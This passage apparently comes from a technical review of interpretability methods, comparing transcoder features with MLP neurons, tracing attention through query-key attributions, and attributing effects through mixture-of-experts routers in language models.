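Every model needs its own transcoder, and the number of weights in a CLT grows with the square of the number of layers. Zhuo and colleagues used 32,768 features per layer. With Qwen's residual stream of 4,096 numbers, that comes to about 89 billion output weights, eleven times the model's parameter count. They trained on 3.2 billion tokens, which would take about 39 hours on 128 GPUs at the fastest speed they reported. By the end of training, 41.2% of the JumpReLU features had stopped activating, wasting some of the capacity.

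A CLT can also change the path itself. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where the answer is "Denmark". A graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The CLT reduced this chain to features in layer 1, which is easier to read. But in the per-layer graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark also strengthened each other from layer to layer. If the original model does the same, the CLT hides part of how it works, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know which layers do the computation.

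Another problem is that the features depend on the transcoder's size and random starting weights. As the "digital" example shows, several features can share what a person would call one concept. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* counts how many features have a close match in a second training run on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a match, but in a dictionary of a million, only 22,000 did, or about 2%. The matched features were active more often than the rest, but even in the smaller dictionary they accounted for only 30% of all activations.

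### Neurons inside the transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues compared features with neurons by setting every neuron below a threshold to zero and treating the rest as features. The neurons did substantially worse than either kind of transcoder on all the paper's measures. Arora and colleagues reopened the question in January 2026 by showing that neurons can give circuits as sparse as those from SAEs.

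*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, from October 2026, offers a possible explanation by showing that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. A "neuron feature" has input and output weights that both match those of a single neuron, typically with cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7. In the late layers of the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 27 billion parameters, neuron features made up 37.1% of the transcoder's features and 82.8% of its activations. In the 1-billion-parameter model, they made up only 5.9% of the features but 57.9% of the activations. Early layers had hardly any.

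The neuron features also seem to account for most of what the transcoder gets right. The researchers compared the slopes of the transcoder's outputs with respect to its inputs to the corresponding slopes of the real MLP. The slopes matched well for the neuron features but mostly did not for the others.

The direct comparison used only the strongest neuron activations in each layer and treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units.

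| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Reconstructing the MLP's output | Transcoders did better |
| Matching the original model's predictions | Neurons did better, after training a linear correction |
| Finding a unit that detects a given concept | Neurons did as well or better on all eight transcoders compared |
| Detecting a specific two-word phrase | The chosen transcoder feature was active on the phrase 75.6% of the time, the chosen neuron almost never |
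| Consistency of the strongest activations | About equal |
| Consistency over the full range of activations | Transcoders did better |
| Replacement score with 10 to 100 active units per token | Some transcoders did better than neurons, others did not |

The second result favours neurons less than it appears to. Without the correction, the pruned neurons reproduced the model's predictions poorly. The correction was also trained directly to match those predictions, whereas an ordinary transcoder is trained only to reconstruct MLP outputs.

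### The case for neurons in autumn 2026

Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026 as a working hypothesis. The essay argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. Cammarata now thinks the famous cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape found in both cat faces and the fronts of some cars. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames.

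For language models, the essay counts neuron "poles", the positive and negative sides of a neuron. A gated neuron has two poles because its input product can have either sign while the gate is open. If the example neuron from the first section had an input product of −1.5 instead of 1.5, it would subtract 2.64 copies of its output vector from the residual stream rather than add them.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and Cammarata did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. The essay explains the offshoots as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron expands to neighbouring cases during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

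An experiment on image models tests superposition more directly. If networks combine unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, smaller networks should do this more. Cammarata trained an improved version of an early image classifier at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. The smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for all cars instead of several for different kinds of car, but these neurons did not combine unrelated concepts. The architectural improvements alone raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost none to 99–100%. It is less clear how well these results carry over to language models.

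Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model with the 1.7% result. This is a fairer comparison than the rise from 1.7% to 90% in language models, which, as the blogger thezvi points out, is not like-for-like. Because the model is the same, the difference between 1.7% and 70% must come from better tools, a more generous standard, or both.

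*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token.

The first test zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each forward pass. The model's average prediction loss rose by only 2.9%, so its predictions seem to depend mostly on the strong activations. This matters for interpretation because a neuron's strongest activations are also the easiest to describe.

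In the second test, Tigges and colleagues studied what each neuron does rather than which texts activate it. They traced the earlier neurons that drive it and the later ones that use its output, then clustered these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one much more important than the rest. Some were still polysemantic.

For the third test, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Another model used a description to predict whether the neuron would activate in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts. This is fairly easy, because even a rough description such as "about Colorado" rules out most random text. A harder test was to predict the neuron's activation at every token. When the researchers replaced the real values with these predictions at strong activations, they undid 73% of the recoverable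 damage from ablating the neuron. The descriptions also helped a model write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Later that month, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a tool called the J-lens to interpret what each neuron adds to the residual stream. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. Both were at Anthropic, where Ameisen and colleagues had developed attribution graphs.

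They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description, which covers only what activates it, does not mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic when we list its inputs, but its output has a clear meaning.

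The 1% result therefore does not confirm Cammarata's 90%. Cammarata would count a neuron that promotes one concept in cooking recipes and an unrelated one in legal texts as having two jobs, but that neuron would not add two unrelated concepts at once. Tigges and colleagues count the distinct circuits in which a neuron has an important effect. All three results make neurons look more interpretable, but none gives the proportion of neurons that have a single meaning in every sense.

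*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a companion study by the same researchers, tested neurons in practical safety work. The study selected neurons in open-weight models by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons can evidently be useful without extra training, even without a complete or exact account of what they do.

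### Objections and open problems

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers the definition of a single meaning too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and thought several of the examples still looked polysemantic. The "do it yourself" neuron, for example, has one job if a shared history is enough to link meanings, but at least two if one description must fit every input. Cammarata acknowledges in the essay that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations are included.

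Nanda's other objection would hold even if the 90% estimate were right. The Hindustan Times reports that Nanda worries we may understand part of what a neuron does with no guarantee that we understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects could have a very different role when it is active together with another neuron, such as one for socks, and labels for single neurons would not show this.

The sparsity result has a similar gap. Removing most of the weak activations barely changes the average loss, but a rare behaviour could still depend on them because it contributes little to that average. This matters most for safety, where rare behaviours are often the ones researchers want to find.

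It is also unclear whether the descriptions work on unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. An explanation is most valuable when we cannot predict what the model will do from reading the prompt.

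Other evidence does not clearly favour either side. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* finds that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept are consistently polysemantic. But a neuron's activations for different concepts tend to fall in different ranges, with little overlap. If so, a neuron together with a range of activation might be a better unit than a whole neuron.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that superposition occurs in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Another is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama 3.1 8B, 458,752 neurons write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension.

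This would help with labelling neurons, but tracing paths would still be difficult because most connections between neurons go through the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues had the same problem with features. The weights between two features can imply a strong connection even if the two are never active together. An attribution graph avoids these connections because it includes only units active on the prompt, but a map of the whole model's connections would have to filter them out.

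### A comparison that could settle the question

No published comparison has tested neurons and learned features as steps of a path under equal conditions. Such a test would need the same model, prompts, target and number of active units per token. It would also have to treat omissions equally, because a feature graph collects what its features miss in error nodes, while a neuron graph can leave out weak neurons entirely. To compare faithfulness fairly, researchers would have to ablate the error nodes in one and the omitted neurons in the other.

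The most informative test would be to predict the effects of interventions in the original model. Researchers could pick connections at random from both graphs, change the source unit, and check whether the target unit and the output changed as predicted. Random selection matters because researchers usually choose the examples in published graphs by hand. The same judge should also score the descriptions of both kinds of unit on ordinary and unusual texts, giving more weight to units that influence the output more. Without this weighting, a method could score well by describing many units that hardly affect the output.

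Some transcoder features do not correspond to neurons. If adding them to a neuron graph clearly improved its predictions on new prompts, training a transcoder would be worthwhile. Otherwise, researchers could trace the neurons directly. The answer may differ between early and late layers, because features that do correspond to neurons are rare in the early layers but account for most of the activity in many of the late ones.

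## Including attention in the path

Whether the steps of a path are neurons or learned features, every link between two token positions runs through attention heads. Most tracing methods, including those of Ameisen et al. and Arora et al., hold the heads' attention weights fixed, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended where it did.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph for this prompt has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen, et al., 2025) points out that this edge only means the model said "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". The graph doesn't show why the model attended there, and the paper says that for many prompts this missing information makes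 the graph useless.

### A neuron that frozen attention hides

An attention head chooses which tokens to take information from, then copies information from them. With $x_q$ the normalised residual vector at the query token (the one receiving information) and $x_k$ the vector at a key token,

$$s_{qk} = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad A_{qk} = \frac{e^{s_{qk}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{qj}}}, \qquad \text{output}_q = \sum_k A_{qk}\, W_{OV}\, x_k$$

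An attention head's query-key (QK) step uses $W_{QK}$, which combines the query and key weights, to compute the attention weights $A_{qk}$. Its output-value (OV) step uses $W_{OV}$, which combines the value and output weights, to determine what the head copies. If $A_{qk}$ is frozen, only the OV step can receive credit.

Suppose a prompt has two tokens, and a head at the second token attends to both. A neuron at the first token has an activation of 2.0, and its only effect is to raise that token's attention score from 0 to 2.0. The second token's score is 0. With an attention weight of 1, copying from the first token would add 4 to the target, and copying from the second would add nothing.

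| | First token's score | Weight on first token | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 2.0 | 0.88 | 3.52 |
| Neuron set to zero | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

Ablating the neuron lowers the target by 1.52. But if we freeze the attention weights at 0.88 and 0.12, changing the neuron's activation has no effect on the target, so the neuron scores zero and drops out of the path.

Even when gradients pass through the softmax, attribution patching can underestimate a neuron's effect. In this example, it estimates the effect at 0.84, about half the real value. If the neuron's activation were 6.0, ablating it would lower the target by 1.99, but the estimate would be only 0.06, because the softmax is almost flat once a head attends nearly completely to one token. Integrated gradients would estimate both effects correctly.

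Freezing attention also makes a finished graph harder to test. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) builds graphs with frozen attention but tests them by swapping features in a model whose attention can change. According to the paper, this mismatch is a plausible cause of some of its failed predictions.

### Why attention has no neurons

MLP neurons are natural units because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. In attention, the softmax acts across token positions, not on the coordinates of a query or key. Applying the same rotation to all of a head's queries and keys leaves their dot products, and therefore the attention weights, unchanged. Rotary position encodings, which many current models use, allow fewer such rotations but still mix coordinates in pairs. Rotating a head's values also leaves its output unchanged if the output weights undo the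 rotation, so no single coordinate inside a head is a natural unit.

Another obstacle is that an attention score is a product of two vectors, so the credit belongs to pairs. Leaving out normalisation, neuron $i$ at the query token and neuron $j$ at the key token jointly contribute

$$h_i\, h_j\; d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j$$

where $h$ is a neuron's activation and $d$ its output vector. After 20 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, each token has 286,720 neurons that could contribute, which makes about 82 billion pairs for one head and one pair of tokens. A prompt of 100 tokens has 5,050 pairs of tokens, counting each token with itself, and doubling the prompt's length roughly quadruples that number.

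The QK and OV steps may also depend on different features. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) searches for features that matter in both steps, but acknowledges that the features a head copies may not be the ones that determine where it attends.

Finally, one function may involve several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested this with multi-token transcoders, auxiliary networks whose features move between tokens using mixtures of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. They took this as moderate evidence that functions are distributed over heads, but described all their results as preliminary.

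### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues, at Anthropic, handle the pairs by using learned features, of which only a few are active at a time. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and write each token's vector as a sum of active features, a constant bias and an error. The attention score then splits exactly into pairs:

$$s_{qk} = \Big(\sum_i a_i f_i + b + e_q\Big)^{\top} W_{QK} \Big(\sum_j a_j f_j + b + e_k\Big)$$

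Here $a$ is a feature's activation, $f$ its direction, $b$ the bias and $e$ the error. Suppose a query feature has an activation of 2, a key feature has an activation of 3, and their directions have an interaction of 0.5 under the head's weights. The pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. If the interaction between the query-side bias and the key feature is 0.2, that pair adds 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 for any query token.

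To connect this to an attribution graph, they also need to know which heads carry each edge. Two features ten layers apart could be linked by an enormous number of chains of heads. They avoid this by placing feature nodes at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The share of an edge from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$ that head $h$ carries, which they call its head loading, is

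$$a_s\, a_t\,\big(f_t^{\top} W_{OV}^{h} f_s\big)\, A^{h}_{ts}$$

The drawback is that the edges also have to cross the original MLPs, which are nonlinear, so the attributions may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

In the Sally example, the heads that copy the name respond to key-side features for names in general and for names of aunts or uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys of these heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. This required changing roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, which suggests that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

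Their most interesting case is a yes-or-no question, "The color of a banana is yellow?" Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others attend when they don't. They found no clear evidence that the model works out the colour of a banana and compares it with "yellow". Similar kinds of features at "banana" feed both answers, so a graph that adds up all the heads hides the main difference between the two cases. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also responded differently to correct and incorrect sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23 and 18 + 6 = 23.

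Explaining an attention score still leaves much of the attention weight unexplained, because a softmax can give a token a high weight either when its own score is high or when the others are low. Kamath and colleagues can list the contributions at every token, including negative ones, but a person has to look through them to find which competing tokens mattered. Error nodes are another limit. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads attended to the option marked by a "correct answer" feature, but errors hid how the model had worked out which answer was correct.

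Other researchers split the query-key step without sparse autoencoder features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for low-dimensional subspaces in which queries and keys align. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposes the weights themselves. It finds that one head in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit attends to the previous token partly because query components for "follow a name" pair with a key component for "names".

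### What a head does outside one prompt

A query-key attribution explains one head's attention between two tokens in one prompt. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool that gives a broader view by combining these attributions with attention patterns over a large body of text. The paper applies the tool to several heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

One early attention head was already known to measure the width of a line of text. It also connects the pieces of long words and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The attributions for years showed a simple pairing of the "1" with the three digits after it. They did not reveal that the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, which Luger and colleagues found by trying different years in the same sentence.

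Another head seemed to connect places and people in no obvious pattern. Luger and colleagues guessed that it attends to the odd one out and wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country, though one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. In an ordinary passage about Zambia, however, the same head attended strongly from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a", because an earlier head had copied Zambian features to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

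These cases also show how heads differ from neurons. A neuron always writes along one direction, so if it has two unrelated jobs, later layers need input from other neurons to distinguish them. A head can write different information in different directions, up to 128 in Llama 3.1 8B, so it can do several jobs that later layers can distinguish.

### Replacing heads with smaller units

Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, which He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, introduced, is the attention counterpart of a transcoder. It replaces a layer's heads with thousands of smaller ones, each of which writes along a single direction. At token $i$, the activation of small head $h$ is

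$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\,(w_v^h \cdot x_j)$$

where $w_v^h$ contains the head's value weights. Only the heads with the largest activations contribute to the output, each adding $z_i^h w_o^h$, with $w_o^h$ its output direction. Training minimises the difference between this output and that of the original attention layer.

He et al. trained replacements for every attention layer of Pythia-160M and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, each replacement layer has about 32,000 small heads instead of the original 32. It uses 128 of them per token and has eight times as many parameters as the original attention layer. In Pythia, an automated test found the small heads about as interpretable as sparse autoencoder features: they scored better in 6 comparisons, worse in 3 and tied in 15.

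The units can be very specific. For "36+62=" in Llama, three small heads carry information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three.

About a quarter of the small heads corresponded to several original heads. One small head in Pythia, which predicts a repeated "you", drew almost equally on two original heads in the same layer. This fits Jermyn and colleagues' results. But Luger and colleagues say they have not confirmed any case in a real language model where a function is hard to see in any one head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. The "you" head would not qualify, because both original heads behind it repeat earlier text on their own.

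Lorsa simplifies what a head copies much more than where it attends. When He and colleagues reduced the size of the queries and keys, performance fell sharply, so they kept the original size and made groups of small heads share query and key weights, leaving only 256 separate sets per layer in Llama. Most of the small heads were also inactive. Luger and colleagues add that single output directions can split one general function, such as copying any repeated word, into many units.

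A later system from the same research group adds some of the missing information. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* reports that the system combines Lorsa heads with transcoders in graphs for Qwen3-1.7B and lists the pairs of features that make each Lorsa head attend to a token.

### Training the model to attend to less

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the model instead of the tracing method. Their unit is the attention edge, a connection between two tokens in one head. They continue training an existing model with a random gate on every edge:

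$$G_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j G_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, v_j$$

A gate of 0 removes the edge completely, which an ordinary softmax cannot do. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss below a limit. When the loss is below the limit, training puts more weight on closing gates.

In GPT-2, only 0.22% of the edges stayed active, and the target loss was 3.50, compared with a loss of 3.48 before. In OLMo-7B, 0.44% stayed active, and the target loss was 2.29, compared with 2.25 before. Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. On a task of copying a string of letters, 9 heads, down from 61, accounted for 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right letter. Across all tasks and both models, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

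Draye and colleagues also trained cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 before and after the change. The sparse model needed, on average, 16.1 times fewer pairs of key and query tokens to account for 90% of an edge in an attribution graph. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five of its heads carried 80% of the influence from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. The keys of those five heads depended mainly on features for "opposite" and "large". Kamath and colleagues had studied a French version of the prompt in Haiku and found heads that depended on "opposite" features in the query and, to a lesser extent, on "adjective" features in the key.

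The main drawback is that the simple circuit belongs to the retrained model, which may work differently from the original even when their predictions are similar. The method is therefore better suited to building an interpretable model than to explaining one already in use. The training sequences were also short (64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo), so it is unclear whether so few edges would be enough for long documents.

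### Tracing attention in the original model

ACC++, a method that Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced, needs one forward pass and no extra training. It takes its directions from the head's own weights. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the query-key matrix into paired directions $u_r$ and $v_r$ with strengths $\sigma_r$:

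$$s_{qk} = \sum_r \sigma_r\,(x_q \cdot u_r)(v_r \cdot x_k)$$

The unit, which they call a signal, is whatever one earlier component writes along one of these directions. The component can be a head, a whole MLP block or the original token vector. To explain why a head attends to a token, ACC++ does the following:

1. Score every signal by its effect on the actual attention weight, using integrated gradients.
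2. Remove the highest-scoring signal and recompute the weight.
3. Repeat until the weight falls below a threshold.
4. Trace the heads that sent the removed signals in the same way.

The attribution scores take the softmax into account, so a signal that raises every token's score equally gets no credit. An earlier version of the method ignored the softmax and produced much larger circuits. For name completion in Gemma 2 2B, the average circuit shrank from 688 components and 7,086 edges to 87 components and 215 edges.

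The signals also show differences that a list of heads would not. In GPT-2 small, the same head copies the right name whether that name comes first or second in the sentence, but it receives different signals in the two cases. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal automatically labeled "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

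Such descriptions passed a statistical test for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. The test is lenient because a description only has to fit a signal's strongest examples more often than it fits random text. ACC++ also stops when it reaches an MLP, which is a more serious limitation for neuron-level work. It can show that an MLP block caused a head to attend somewhere, but not which neurons were responsible or what activated them.

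Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, trace paths through MLPs. Their method, Unpack, treats attention and MLPs as two versions of the same operation, $\phi(S)\,U$, in which scores $S$ select from a set of values $U$.

| | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Scores $S$ | matches between queries and keys | each neuron's input before the nonlinearity |
| Selection $\phi$ | softmax | ReLU or a similar function |
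| Values $U$ | value vectors at each token | each neuron's output weights |

Unpack starts from the answer's logit and divides a component's credit among the values it selected, then among the earlier components that produced the scores. It repeats this back to the input tokens. The full version splits a head's credit equally among its keys, queries and values. The method does not require gradients or ablations.

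Chen and colleagues tested several versions of Unpack on 100 name-completion prompts in GPT-2 small. When credit went only through the keys, the best version ranked the right name as the most important input token on 21% of prompts. Adding queries and values raised this to 97%. Unpack also recovered three known connections in the circuit, including that the heads that suppress the repeated name had the strongest influence on the queries of the heads that copy the right one. In four Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, it ranked the right name first on every prompt.

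Chen and colleagues tested Unpack only on name completion, a task whose circuit was already known. This matters because they recovered the known connections by looking separately at keys, queries or values. In an overall ranking, MLPs and early heads can score highly just because so many paths run through them. The number of paths also grows so quickly with depth that Unpack has to discard weak ones. Because the method describes one run without changing anything, the paths it finds still need to be tested by ablation.

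Unpack divides credit among individual neurons as it traces backward, but its published paths show whole MLP blocks. GPT-2 and Pythia have ungated MLPs, in which each neuron has one set of input weights. To trace neuron paths through attention in models such as Llama, the method would need to keep neurons as separate steps in the path and divide credit between the two inputs of a gated neuron.

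## Mixture-of-experts, state-space and masked-diffusion language models

Most of the models in the previous sections send every token through the same MLPs, use attention heads to move information between tokens, and predict tokens one at a time, in order. Mixture-of-experts models choose different MLPs for different tokens. State-space models replace attention with a memory that they update at each token. Masked-diffusion models fill in many tokens over several steps, in any order. Each of these changes breaks a different part of the tracing methods.

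### Why gradients miss the router's choices

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many small MLPs, called experts. A router scores them for each token and selects a few, for example 8 of 256 in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. With $p_e$ the router's weight for expert $e$, which is zero for experts it does not select, the experts' combined output is

$$m = \sum_e p_e \sum_j h_j^e\, d_j^e$$

The neurons are the same kind of unit as before, each with an activation $h_j^e$ and output weights $d_j^e$. The difficulty comes from the selection of experts, which changes abruptly.

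Suppose a router selects one expert and gives it a weight of 1. Expert A's score is 0.9 plus 0.1 times the activation of an earlier neuron, and expert B's score is 1.0. The neuron's activation is 2.0, so A's score is 1.1, and the router selects A, which adds 3 to the target. If we ablate the neuron, the router selects B, which adds 1, so the neuron's effect is 2. But the target is flat on both sides of the point where the scores cross, so attribution patching gives the neuron an attribution of zero. Integrated gradients can recover a neuron's effect on a softmax attention pattern, but here it also gives zero, because it averages slopes that are all zero.

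In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this problem for whole experts. At the last token of multiple-choice questions, they replaced one selected expert with an unselected one in up to three layers. They recorded the change in the logit difference between the reference answer and its strongest competitor, then compared it with several predictions, including one from the five-step version of Zhang and Wang's second-order correction.

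On 24 questions, the five-step prediction had an average error of 0.055 in Qwen3.6 and 0.122 in Gemma 4. When Xu and colleagues forced later layers to keep their original experts, the errors fell to 0.0002 and 0.0014. Using 20 steps instead of five barely reduced the errors. Nearly all the error therefore came from later layers switching experts.

Holding the experts fixed while tracing can make individual effects wrong, and a neuron that mainly changes which experts the router selects would disappear from the path. When Xu and colleagues held the experts fixed, the average size of the effects was still over 90% of its normal value.

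Xu and colleagues instead added an estimate of the switches. They recorded the router scores and the outputs of candidate experts, including some that the router had not selected, and used them to build a simplified model of the later layers. They estimated each effect in it twice, once with later choices free ($S_{\text{free}}$) and once with them fixed ($S_{\text{fixed}}$):

$$\hat\Delta = \hat\Delta_{\text{second-order}} + S_{\text{free}} - S_{\text{fixed}}$$

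The table gives the average errors in logits on all 158 questions, which came from three benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | Attribution patching | Second-order, five steps | With estimated switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, MMLU-Pro | 0.0676 | 0.0626 | 0.0250 |
| Qwen3.6, SuperGPQA | 0.0557 | 0.0500 | 0.0185 |
| Qwen3.6, HLE | 0.0357 | 0.0327 | 0.0125 |
| Gemma 4, MMLU-Pro | 0.1478 | 0.1144 | 0.0602 |
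| Gemma 4, SuperGPQA | 0.0975 | 0.0722 | 0.0412 |
| Gemma 4, HLE | 0.1031 | 0.0653 | 0.0507 |

Better estimates also helped find the most important replacements. In Qwen3.6, the new method found 79% of the five combinations with the largest effects out of 32, compared with 63% for the five-step method. The gain in Gemma 4, from 78% to 83%, was about as large as its standard error.

For now, the prediction takes more computation than running the model with the experts replaced. The prediction would be more useful for neurons, which are too numerous to ablate one at a time, but Xu and colleagues did not test them.

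### Neurons inside the experts

The simplest way to score a neuron in an expert is to include the router's weight. Ying, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, used the formula

$$f = p_e\,(x \cdot g_j)(d_j \cdot t)$$

where $g_j$ contains the neuron's gate weights and $t$ is the unembedding vector of a token in the answer. If the router's weight is 0.25, the gate product is 2.0 and the neuron's output weights match the token by 0.4, the score is 0.25 × 2.0 × 0.4 = 0.2.

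As printed, the formula uses the gate product instead of the neuron's full activation, which can give too high a score to a neuron whose gate is closed. The example neuron from the first section has an activation of about −0.11 when its gate product is −4.0, so it writes almost nothing. If its output weights matched the token by −0.4, the formula would still give it a score of 0.4, twice that of the active neuron above. Using $h_j$ in place of $x \cdot g_j$ would avoid this.

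The score also measures only a neuron's direct contribution to the answer, as Yu and Ananiadou's value score does. It leaves out the neuron's indirect effects through activating later neurons or changing which experts later routers select.

Ying and colleagues applied the formula to 13 models and kept neurons that scored in the top 0.1% of their layer for at least one token of the answer. Shared experts, which run on every token, dominated in the models that have them. On a general-knowledge benchmark, the ten experts that most often contained high-scoring neurons were all shared. This is partly a result of the formula, in which a shared expert has a weight of 1, while a routed expert usually has a smaller weight and scores zero when the router does not select it.

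Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, asked whether neurons for one subject sit together in one expert. They scored each neuron by how much it writes across a set of texts:

$$I_j^e = \|d_j^e\| \sqrt{\sum_t \big(p_e(t)\,h_j^e(t)\big)^2}$$

The score includes the length of the output weights, so it is not affected by the rescaling of SwiGLU neurons that can distort a ranking by activation. But the formula has no target, so it measures how active a neuron is on medical texts, for example, and not whether the neuron helps answer a medical question.

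Zhou and colleagues compared nine groups of texts in six models. The groups differed in subject, language and task format. They kept the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Two samples from the same group shared 58–74% of these neurons, and samples from different groups shared 15–24%. Random sets would share about 6%. Format mattered as well as subject, since multiple-choice and free-text samples on the same subject shared only 35% on average across the selection sizes tested.

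The neurons for a subject were concentrated in some experts but not confined to them. About 13–23% of experts had an unusually large share of the neurons specific to one group, and together held 66–83% of them. The same experts also contained neurons for other subjects, so a path made of whole experts would merge neurons for different subjects.

During pretraining, the ranking of neurons kept changing between neighbouring checkpoints even when the ranking of experts looked stable. Zhou and colleagues also used their scores to prune models, and keeping 75% of the neurons preserved 91–98% of average performance. They identified sets of neurons but did not trace connections between them.

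Explaining a path through a mixture-of-experts model also requires explaining why the router selected an expert. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) estimated how ablating sparse autoencoder features would affect the router's selection, and used these estimates to find the features that best predict each choice. In gpt-oss-20b, the 20 most predictive features for an expert fell into about 11 of 50 clusters of meaning on average, whereas random features would fall into about 17. Experts therefore seem to serve several loosely related topics, which fits Zhou and colleagues' results. Descriptions based on these features predicted the router's choices with a score of 0.49, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based on tokens.

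These features could serve as the missing graph nodes between earlier layers and a router's choice, just as query and key features help explain an attention score. Lasy and colleagues explained one router at a time and did not build such a graph.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* comes closest to tracing a neuron path in a mixture-of-experts model. In its preliminary study of two Qwen models and Gemma 4 26B-A4B, some experts accounted for much more of the influence in a single attribution graph than others. Because these graphs use gradients, they do not capture the effect of switching experts.

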